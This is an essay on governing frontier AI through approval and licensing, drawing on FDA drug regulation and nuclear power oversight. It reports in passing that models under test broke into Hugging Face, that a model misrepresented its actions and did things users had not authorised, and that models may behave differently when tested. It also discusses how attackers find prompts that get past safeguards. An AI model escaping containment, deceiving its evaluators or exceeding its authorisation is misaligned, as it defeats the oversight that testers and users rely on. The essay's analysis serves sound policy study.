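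For AI, the most important feature of drug regulation may be how early it starts. A drug company needs permission before it gives a new compound to even one volunteer. An AI developer can use a new model across its own systems for months before release. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a law that required approval only before sale would not have covered them. Carpenter and Ezell add that a failed drug does no harm on a shelf, whereas a thief can copy and run an unreleased model. They therefore ask whether approval should also cover large training runs and data centres.

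### Proposals to copy the process for AI

The best-known advocate of an FDA for AI is now Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research that underlies modern AI. In October 2026, Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quoted him as saying that drug makers do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA, and that AI should have at least as much. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* reports an interview the next month in which he said companies should give an independent authority strong statistical evidence that a model "does more good than harm" before they release it.

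Weighing benefits against risks is harder for a general-purpose AI model than for a drug. A drug reviewer weighs the benefit for one disease against one set of side effects, while a reviewer of a general-purpose model would have to weigh the total benefits to a billion users against a small chance of catastrophe. Under most detailed proposals, reviewers would assess only safety.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants the burden of proof to fall on the developer, who would answer to an agency with full access to the model and the power to audit. Developers would also have to report harms that appear after release. She argues that careful testing once put a drug company at a disadvantage, and that compulsory testing removed this disadvantage because rivals had to test too. This is the best answer to Anthropic's complaint that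 a company cannot slow down alone. But Javorsky overstates the law when she says that a new drug must match existing treatments. American law requires proof that the drug works for its intended use, and a comparison with a placebo can be enough.

*Certified Safe* develops the idea in the most detail, although it borrows more from aircraft certification than from the FDA. Any model above a compute threshold would need a training authorisation recording the developer's plans, capability forecasts and security measures. During training, the regulator and developer would list requirements and design an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue conditions for its use.

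*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a slower start. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment for each, and perhaps eventually need approval, as they would for a rocket launch. Side by side, the stages correspond roughly like this:

| Stage for a drug | Equivalent for a frontier model | Main difficulty |
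|---|---|---|
| Animal tests, then permission for human trials | Risk assessment, then permission for a large training run | Developers cannot reliably forecast what a model will be able to do |
| Phase I, in a few volunteers | Tests on isolated computers, then limited internal use | The model may get out, as OpenAI's did |
| Phases II and III, in patients | Tests of dangerous capabilities, then release to selected users | No agreed measure of success for the worst risks |
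| FDA review | A regulator checks the results against a list of requirements | The list may omit new kinds of harm |
| Advisory committee | A public panel of outside experts | Many of the experts work for developers |
| Label | Permitted uses and compulsory safeguards | No equivalent of doctors and pharmacists to apply them |
| Reports of harmful effects | Compulsory incident reports | Victims may not know that AI was involved |
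| Withdrawal | An order to switch the model off | Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded |

### What clean tests can prove

Hinton asks for statistical evidence, and a short calculation gives an idea of how much a developer could supply. Suppose that a model fails with the same small probability p at each use, and that a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is

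(1 − p)^n

The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, 10,000 clean tests put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in 10,000, which still allows 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The true rate could be far lower, or zero, but 10,000 tests are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion clean tests.

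Drug trials can also miss rare harms. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 cases among a million users. This is one reason the FDA keeps monitoring drugs after approval.

The rule rests on assumptions that AI tests often fail to meet. If the 10,000 tests are rewordings of 100 situations, and the model behaves the same way in every version of a situation, the tester has only 100 independent trials. The bound is then about 3%, or up to 30 million failures in a billion uses. The tests must also be a random sample of real use, which is difficult when nobody knows what people will do with a new model. The model, its instructions and its tools must stay the same, and the grader must notice every failure.

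The assumption of random sampling fails when misuse is deliberate. Suppose that one prompt in ten million gets past a model's safeguards. A run of 10,000 random tests has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a prompt. An attacker searches for one and, after finding it, can use it every time and post it online, so for that attacker the safeguards fail close to 100% of the time. It is then more useful to estimate how much skill and effort an attack takes, but there is no formula as simple as 3/n for doing so.

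Developers try to answer it by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teamers likewise tend to test what someone has already imagined.

### Where a model differs from a drug

A drug has a fixed composition, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of patients and apply them to the next one. An AI model changes whenever its developer updates it, and customers can retrain it or connect it to new tools. Strictly, results from before a change are not evidence about the changed model. A workable law would have to say how large a change creates a new product, and regulators would probably have to accept some evidence from earlier versions. Deciding which models to cover is also harder than it is for drugs. *Frontier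 AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field and still score poorly on general benchmarks.

The FDA also approves a drug for a stated use. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, which weakens the contrast with AI, but they can lose their licences and patients can sue them. Carpenter and Ezell stress how much the FDA relies on professions like medicine, and no equivalent profession stands between an AI product and its user.

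Medicines and AI differ most in how well their harms are understood. Pharmacologists have measured liver damage from drugs for decades, and know where to look for it and roughly what follows. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to some of AI's harms, or even list them all. They regard this difference, along with the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions, as perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI, but they think neither problem makes approval impossible.

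Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Drug trials often conceal who is receiving the real drug, because patients and doctors who know may act differently. An AI model may itself react to being tested, so the tester would have to conceal the test from it. Tests still catch many problems. According to Entrepreneur, OpenAI held back a new model in the autumn of 2026 after tests found that it misrepresented its actions and did things users had not authorised. However, OpenAI made that decision itself. A passing result would also be weaker evidence of safety for a model capable of deception than for a drug.

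In some respects, approval before sale suits AI better than it suits medicine. *Certified Safe* notes that very few models would cross a high compute threshold, so a regulator could examine each one closely. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could detect unreported training runs, since these need large data centres. They add that this could change as cheaper training lets in more developers and strict national rules push some of the work abroad. A foreign model can harm people everywhere, so they consider common international rules much more important for AI than for drugs. For drugs, at least, fears of a regulatory race to the bottom proved wrong. Europe's rules used to be looser than America's, and many observers now consider them stricter.

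Carpenter and Ezell would let AI approval develop by experiment, beginning with lighter duties such as registration and incident reports. US drug law grew that way, from labeling rules in 1906 to a full veto over new drugs in 1962. But that process depended on disasters from which the country could recover, and they concede that the worst AI risks might not allow recovery. This is a strong reason to set up an approval system before anyone is sure how strict it should be.

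### Delay, fees and capture

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product, or by rejecting or delaying a good one. A patient injured by an approved drug can complain to a newspaper, a court or a member of Congress, but when a patient dies waiting for a good drug to be approved, usually nobody learns of the error. Javorsky favours an FDA for AI, but thinks this difference makes regulators too cautious.

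Her evidence is that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010. Regulation can explain only part of this, because the fall began well before the 1962 law, and researchers may have made the easier discoveries first. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's effect more directly, arguing in 1973 that it had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half. Defenders of the law reply that many of the missing drugs would not have worked, and that the law was meant to keep them out. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody finished testing those drugs.

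Complaints about slow reviews led Congress to pass the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992. Drug companies began paying fees to the FDA, which hired more reviewers and promised to meet deadlines. Meadows reports that the law allowed a 60% increase in review staff, and that by 2002 the FDA was to finish every review of a new drug within 10 months. The FDA met nearly all of its targets, which suggests that the earlier delays were partly due to a lack of money.

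But by the early 2020s, fees from the companies it regulates covered about two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs, and the agency negotiates its targets with those companies. Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, although the FDA disputed some of their data. Deadlines may therefore have made reviews faster but less careful.

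Congress does at least set the system of drug fees by statute, and a company owes its application fee whether or not the drug succeeds. AI developers would also fund the testing body that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in 2026, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The body would start without either protection, because developers would at first take part voluntarily.

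Delay would probably do more harm in AI than in medicine. Developers replace frontier models within months, so a ten-month review might end after the model was out of date. An update that fixed a security flaw might also have to wait for review. The FDA partly addresses delay through accelerated approval. Since 1992, this has let some drugs for serious diseases onto the market on early signs such as tumour shrinkage, provided that the firm goes on to prove a real benefit. A regulator could similarly allow a developer to release a model to a few users, then widen access as evidence accumulated. The poor record of follow-up studies on drugs suggests that the regulator should widen access only after the developer has delivered the evidence.

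Approval also favours large firms. Few start-ups can afford the billion dollars' worth of work Hinton mentions, and Javorsky says that small drug companies, which often make the breakthroughs, end up depending on large ones for money or a buyer. *Certified Safe* discusses subsidies for small developers, and a high compute threshold would exempt most of them from approval. The threshold is the better protection, since a subsidised firm would still have to wait for approval.

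Javorsky replies more broadly that strict approval has not stopped American biotechnology from leading the world, with nearly 59% of the sector's global value in 2021. She gives the FDA too much credit for that lead, since patents, public research money and high drug prices also contributed. Still, the figure shows that a country can require approval and keep a large, inventive industry.

### Political pressure in 2025 and 2026

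Unlike the FTC before *Trump v. Slaughter*, the FDA never had formal independence. It belongs to the health department, and a president could always dismiss its commissioner. Much of the protection for its reviews came from the custom of leaving nearly all decisions on individual drugs to career scientists and their immediate supervisors.

That custom weakened under Marty Makary, whom President Trump appointed commissioner in 2025. Makary introduced vouchers for very fast review of drugs that served "national priorities". The White House repeatedly announced vouchers for companies that agreed to cut their prices, according to The Independent's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil*. A committee of senior officials voted on these drugs, but the staff who had reviewed the data could not. When reviewers found gaps in Eli Lilly's application for an obesity pill, a senior official told them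 that they could "overlook the regulations" if the science was sound. The health department replied that the programme put rigorous scientific review first. Richard Pazdur, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, said in January 2026 that the wall between political appointees and reviews had been breached, according to *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says* (Sutter, 2026).

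Pressure could also help a drug that appointees had blocked. Early in 2026 the FDA refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna, after a senior official, Vinay Prasad, overrode the head of the vaccine office. Two days later Makary had to go to the White House, where Trump expressed frustration at his handling of vaccines. BioSpace's *Makary, Prasad Under Fire as FDA Turmoil Reaches President Trump* reports that the FDA then accepted an amended application. The president may well have been right about the vaccine, but Moderna's application advanced because of a White House meeting, and a company with less political influence might have waited much longer.

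Makary defended the FDA's refusal to approve Replimune's melanoma treatment, whose trial had no control group, despite pressure from the industry and the White House. He maintained that every approval or rejection during his tenure had followed the reviewers' recommendation. BioSpace's *Makary defends Replimune melanoma rejection again as FDA tensions build* adds that the FDA had published its reasons under a policy of releasing rejection letters that began in July 2025, which let outsiders check the decision, and that outside analysts found it consistent.

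Makary resigned in May 2026. In November he said that White House and health department aides had pressed the FDA to approve more vaping products and cater to lobbyists, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Former FDA Head Accuses Administration of Favoring Vape Industry* (2026). This is only his side's account, and his departure also involved disputes over abortion medication and the running of the agency.

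Trump chose Heidi Overton, one of his senior aides, as the next FDA commissioner (WTOP News, *Trump picks Dr. Heidi Overton, a top White House aide*, 2026). The Senate has to confirm the commissioner, and Overton lost support there over vaccines, abortion drugs and flavoured vapes. The White House withdrew her nomination in November (Gardner, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*, 2026), which probably leaves the decision to a Congress under Democratic control. Elected legislators, who had not stopped the vouchers, were thus able to block the president's candidate.

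An AI regulator would face at least as much temptation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, expects that a government with the power to approve models would use it to punish companies it dislikes, and thinks the danger is especially great for a product people use to express themselves. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues instead that formal approval procedures would protect developers adequately, even if the constitutional right to free speech covers language models.

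Cato considers FDA-style approval a poor way to govern AI. But after the White House used export controls against Anthropic's models in June 2026, Cato judged informal executive control to be worse in some respects. It argued that under a statute the regulator would have to publish its reasons, companies could appeal, and Congress would have defined the regulator's powers. Cato wants Congress to pass a law limited to significant risks.

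## Nuclear power plants: licences, inspectors and peer review

Unlike drug makers and AI developers, American reactor companies were never left to set their own safety standards. The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until 1954, when Congress allowed private nuclear power plants but required each to have a federal licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now issues those licences and inspects each plant for as long as the plant operates.

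### From construction permit to shutdown

The traditional American route has two steps.

1. Construction permit. The company submits a preliminary design, a study of the site, and an analysis of the accidents that the plant must withstand. NRC engineers review all of this, as does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. The NRC must also hold a hearing.
2. Operating licence. As construction nears its end, the company submits the final design, operating limits and emergency plans. Neighbours and other opponents can ask for another hearing before the company loads fuel.

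A company can therefore spend billions on a plant that it never runs. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion, but in 1983 the county legislature decided that it could not evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC's experts considered the reactor safe, and the agency granted a full licence in 1989, but opposition from elected local politicians had already led the company to agree with the state to close the plant. The same year, the NRC created a combined licence, which settles most questions before construction starts. In July 2026 it proposed to rewrite both licensing routes in a single 553-page rule, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

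The NRC stations its own resident inspectors at the plants. They can go almost anywhere unannounced and read the operator's records. The NRC reassigns them after some years so they don't grow too close to the staff. Anthropic's embedded evaluators would see a company's daily work in much the same way, but at the company's invitation.

An operator must shut a reactor down if it breaches its operating limits. The NRC can also order a shutdown, but is sometimes reluctant to do so. In autumn 2001 it drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, then let the owner keep it running until February. The inspection found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay partly to spare the company money.

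A company needs a licence to run a reactor even if nobody buys the electricity. Licensing operation seems a better pattern for AI than approval before sale, since it would cover systems that a company uses only internally.

### The British safety case

In Britain the operator must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the plant can withstand faults and hazards. The Office for Nuclear Regulation looks for weaknesses in the argument and can withhold permission at set points, such as the first loading of fuel. American rules prescribe more of what a plant must contain, but American applicants must also analyse accidents, so the two systems differ in degree.

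The operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Under a court ruling of 1949, this means taking every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose that an accident would do £10 billion of harm, and that a new pump would halve its probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 a year for 20 years. The expected benefit is

£10 billion × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 20 = £10 million

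An ordinary cost-benefit test would justify paying up to £10 million for the pump. If the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the operator must pay up to £100 million.

There are also upper limits on risk, which came out of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Its chairman, Frank Layfield, recommended in 1987 that the safety authorities publish the levels of risk they considered tolerable, so that the public could comment. They did so the next year, with a limit for members of the public of 1 in 10,000 a year. Officials set this figure themselves, since the legal standard Parliament had passed was "reasonably practicable".

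This duty is attractive for AI mainly because it becomes stricter without new legislation. Once one developer has shown that a safeguard is affordable, its rivals would find it hard to argue that it is impracticable. That would give legal force to what Amodei calls a race to the top.

Safety cases can be unreliable because the people who write them want to show that the system is safe. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that its safety case had missed the danger because the people who wrote it assumed that the aircraft was safe. AI developers have begun to write safety cases too. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, warn that safety cases are no substitute for working through the ways a system could cause harm, because they do not aim to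 cover every way.

### Overseers who wanted the industry to grow

The 1954 law gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the tasks of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The NRC's *Our History* recounts that the AEC had to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back a new industry, and that by the 1960s critics were calling its rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting too weak. In 1965 the AEC received new estimates of the damage a large reactor accident could do. They were higher than those it had published in 1957, and it did not release them until 1973.

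By 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. President Ford signed the law that October, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and a separate energy research agency opened in January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The research agency became part of the Department of Energy two years later.

Congress had been watching the AEC closely all along through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, one of the most powerful committees it has ever had. The committee had 18 members from both chambers and sole charge of every bill on atomic energy. The law required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". It averaged about 20 staff, when an ordinary committee could have four professionals and six clerks. From 1951, the AEC also had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait for a period before carrying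 them out. The committee could block them during that time, a power that the Supreme Court later ruled unconstitutional.

On paper, the committee exceeded what Read asks parliaments to build for AI, but its members shared a mission to develop nuclear power, and secrecy kept other legislators from challenging them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out by joining the Joint Committee. Because the Joint Committee sent both chambers the same bill, members of Congress seldom had alternatives to choose from. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the following year.

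The AEC's history is a warning to the new AI institutes, because Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart both belong to departments that also promote the industry. This matters less while they mainly run tests, but it would matter a great deal if they began to decide whether models could be released. The lesson for parliamentary committees is that expertise and access to secrets do not make members sceptical. A legislature would do better to give several committees a right to the evidence, and to rotate their members, than to give a single AI committee sole responsibility.

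### The arithmetic of core damage

The NRC has set numerical goals for acceptable risk. In 1986 its commissioners decided that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risks of accidental death and fatal cancer that people nearby already faced. In 1990 they approved a benchmark of a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage for each year a reactor runs. Callan (1997), in *Elevation of the Core Damage Frequency Objective*, explains that the goals define "how safe is safe enough" but do not replace the NRC's regulations. Appointed officials made the value judgement about how much risk was acceptable. Callan noted that no goal covered the contamination of land, although Chernobyl had shown how much harm that could do.

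Engineers estimate a plant's figure by probabilistic risk assessment. They start with something going wrong, follow each safety system as it works or fails, and multiply the probabilities. Suppose that a plant loses outside electricity once in ten years, that each of its two backup generators has a 5% chance of failing, and that staff have a 10% chance of not restoring power before the core overheats. The frequency of core damage by this route is

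0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.000025

or 1 in 40,000 per reactor-year, well inside the benchmark. But the sum treats the generators as independent. If there is also a 1% chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both, it becomes

0.1 × (0.0025 + 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.000125

or 1 in 8,000, which breaches it. At Fukushima in 2011 the tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at once. A real assessment adds up a great many such sequences, and an error about what can fail together may matter more than an error in any single failure rate.

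The world has about 440 power reactors. If each exactly met the benchmark, the expected number of core-damage events would be

440 × 1/10,000 = 0.044 a year

or one in roughly 23 years. That is an average, and the chance of at least one in any given decade would be about 36%.

The historical accident rate depends on which events are counted. *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, published by the industry's trade body, the World Nuclear Association, lists three significant accidents at power plants: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten events with core damage, some of them at experimental reactors. In *How safe is nuclear power?*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated the rate from lists compiled by a newspaper and an academic, because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list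 of accidents.

| Basis | Rate per reactor-year | With 440 reactors, one event every |
|---|---|---|
| NRC benchmark | 1 in 10,000 | 23 years |
| World Nuclear Association: 3 accidents in about 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 6,700 | 15 years |
| Rose and Sweeting | 1 in 3,704 | 8 years |
| Visualizing Energy: 10 events in about 19,000 reactor-years | 1 in 1,900 | 4 years |

At the benchmark rate, 20,000 reactor-years should produce two accidents, with about a one-in-three chance of three or more. The industry's count is therefore compatible with the benchmark. A count of ten is not, but most of those ten events happened in the industry's early years, so that count probably overstates the risk today.

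Operating records are too short to test the accident estimates for the newest reactor designs. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments* quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana, who doubts one manufacturer's estimate of one core-damage event in 1.6 million years. By the rule of three, confirming that estimate would take 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or almost 11,000 years of running all the world's reactors.

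### Why there is no such figure for frontier AI

Engineers know how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, and they can list most of the combinations of failures that could damage the core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system may also find new ways to fail while pursuing its task. They compare assessing one to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Under their method, assessors place each risk in a broad band, such as one spanning a factor of ten, and record their assumptions.

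Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no agreed method for modelling AI risk. Tests show whether a model has a capability, but not how often someone will use it to do harm. Incident records are sparse and often omit what the AI contributed. Researchers have built numerical models of some AI-assisted cyberattacks by splitting each attack into steps and asking experts how much AI helps with each. But most of these models treat their inputs as independent, which is the mistake in the generator example. With ten inputs, there are 45 pairs that might be related. As attackers adopt AI, it also gets harder to establish a baseline of what they could do without it.

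None of this rules out licensing. American regulators licensed reactors for almost two decades before the first full probabilistic assessment in 1975. They listed severe accidents, required each plant to withstand them, and added several layers of protection in case the list was incomplete. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, still combine fixed requirements with probabilistic assessment. They doubt that developers can give firm guarantees about the behaviour of models that nobody fully understands. A law could still set fixed requirements for a model's surroundings, such as isolated computers for dangerous tests, but inspectors would have to check that the isolation held.

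### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misleading instruments led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted, although little radiation got out. A valve had stuck in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but nobody had warned the staff at Three Mile Island.

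The power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year, largely to learn from one another's failures. Teams that include engineers from rival companies spend about two weeks at a plant and then rate it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but tells the heads of all the companies, so a poor rating is embarrassing. It can also be expensive, because the industry's insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums.

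In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC also leaves INPO to oversee much of the training of plant staff. A 1998 MIT study linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Even a simple shutdown of this kind costs about $10 million. The decline cannot be credited to INPO alone, because the NRC also tightened its rules on training and emergency planning after 1979.

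### An INPO for AI?

Several writers proposed an AI version in 2026. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, argued in the Los Angeles Times that regulation has to learn about new risks and punish firms that break rules. He thinks an industry body can do the first job better because it has the best experts. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj describes AI companies as "hostages of one another", because one firm's recklessness can push the rest to follow and a disaster at one would hurt them all. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) studied aviation and nuclear power in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* and also found that such bodies can help.

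The phrase about hostages goes back to Joseph Rees, a political scientist who published the standard study of INPO in 1994. His best-known case, the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, also supports the opposite side, because peer pressure became effective there after a public authority closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then pressed the company's board to act, and its top executives left.

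Law also helped give nuclear companies a financial stake in one another's safety. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws a parallel between AI and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what nuclear operators must pay after an accident. Since 1975 the act has also required every reactor owner to contribute when the damage from another owner's accident exceeds that owner's insurance. Each contribution could now be more than $150 million per reactor. AI developers have no such stake in one another's safety. They also compete for the same customers, whereas most power companies in 1979 had a local monopoly and lost nothing by sharing what they knew.

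Victor accepts much of this. He writes that firms regulate themselves partly because they fear stricter government rules, and that the American government may no longer be able to make that threat credible. An INPO for AI would probably still find faults that inspectors missed, but without a regulator to back it, it could not force developers to join or act on its findings.

Some nuclear start-ups are already declining to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme to test new reactors was in INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Oklo, which Sam Altman has backed, hoped to join, while another company said it was too early to commit. Meanwhile, Nieh defended a plan to cut NRC inspections by arguing that the industry's own safety culture was very strong.

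### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a bleaker lesson from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems are complex, so that small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. He thought such systems were bound to have serious accidents occasionally, however good the staff, and that extra safety devices might make matters worse by adding complexity. He therefore wanted to abandon nuclear power.

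Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, looked instead at organisations that rarely fail, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. Under their high reliability theory, these organisations have good records because leaders put safety first, people as well as machines have backup, staff train constantly, and junior staff may stop an operation. In 1993, Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He expected high reliability theory to do better, but found so many near misses, and so much reluctance to learn from them, that he sided mostly with Perrow.

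Rose and Sweeting also read their accident rate as support for Perrow. The rate alone is weak evidence, because the Berkeley group never claimed that accidents would stop. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that the industry had learned from its accidents, depending on which list they used, and this is stronger evidence for Perrow.

If Perrow is right, groups of AI agents will keep causing incidents like the one at Hugging Face, even at careful companies, and AI monitors will add new ways for things to go wrong. Developers would need to make their systems less tightly coupled, with smaller groups of agents, isolated networks and pauses for human approval, or not build some systems at all. If high reliability theory is right, a well-run laboratory has a better chance of preventing such incidents, and there is more reason to inspect its management. But the organisations that the Berkeley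 group studied knew their technology well and changed it slowly, while frontier developers replace theirs every few months under heavy competition. On present evidence, Perrow's theory seems the better guide to frontier AI, although better reporting inside OpenAI might have stopped the attack after its staff noticed the first signs in May.

### Cost, speed and independence

Nuclear regulation may also have been too strict. As with medicines, the harm from excessive caution is hard to see, because people don't usually blame the regulator for deaths from coal smoke when a reactor goes unbuilt. In Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, President Trump complained that the United States had authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but that only two authorised since then had entered commercial operation. He also blamed the NRC's practice of charging applicants by the hour. Joe Dominguez,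 who runs the country's largest nuclear operator, said companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

Regulation explains only part of the decline. Orders for new reactors had dried up before Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Cheap natural gas later made nuclear power harder to sell.

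The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 to decide on extending an old one's licence. It told the NRC to rewrite all its regulations and reconsider its radiation limits. It also pressed the NRC to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, which partly reverses the separation of 1974. Congress had passed a law to make licensing more efficient in 2024, by 88 votes to 2 in the Senate, so the order's aim had democratic support, although its details never went to a vote. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that within a year of the order the NRC had issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades and completed its fastest licence renewal of that type.

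The dispute since then has been about the NRC's independence. The White House said the orders would not remove any of the five commissioners, but three weeks later Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson. Experienced staff have left, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that "interns and fellows" would replace them. In October 2026 the NRC began letting applicants reuse safety data from reactors that the energy and defence departments had tested. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports objections from the Union of Concerned Scientists and others that the change could bypass independent civilian review. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself and that its safety requirements had not changed.

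In November the NRC set deadlines for contested hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), and narrowed the work of its outside safety advisers. The advisory panel's chairman welcomed the narrower role, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). In the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Guerra and Khlaaf blame much of the pressure on the AI industry, whose data centres need electricity quickly. They add that AI companies' investments in the reactor firms that will supply them may weaken those firms' safety culture.

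Deadlines alone need not compromise a regulator; the FDA has worked to them since 1992. The greater worry is that the NRC is losing senior staff and cutting inspections while the president can dismiss its commissioners. Several decades could pass before the accident record shows whether these changes have raised the risk. The United States has 94 power reactors, so at the benchmark rate it should expect one core-damage event about every 106 years. If the changes doubled the risk, it should expect one about every 53 years.

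## Nuclear treaties: what is verified and what is left to states

The NRC has no authority over reactors in other countries or over foreign governments that want a bomb. Governments address these two dangers in separate treaties, though both kinds are often called "nuclear treaties". International inspectors measure nuclear material under the treaties against the spread of weapons, and they can report a government that hides some. Under the plant safety treaties, governments report on themselves and comment on each other's reports. People who want AI treaties modelled on the nuclear ones usually have inspections in mind, although a model that does harm by accident is more like an unsafe reactor than a secret bomb.

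### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, the first resolution of the UN General Assembly set up a commission to work out how to eliminate atomic weapons while letting every country use atomic energy peacefully (Chesterman, *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, 2021). The American government asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, for a plan. Their *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after two officials who led the project.

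The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. A single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want a career in policing, and inspectors who did no research would soon be unable to recognise a new type of plant.

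They proposed instead that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any mine or plant in other hands would then be a violation whatever its stated purpose, so nobody would have to prove hostile intent.

Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan, kept the authority but added harsher enforcement. In his speech of 14 June 1946, which Atomic Archive reproduces in *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for swift punishment of violators that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

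Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called Baruch's plan a device for keeping the American monopoly. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, a scientific adviser warned that October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin then accepted international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of the year ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not proceed without Soviet consent in the Security Council.

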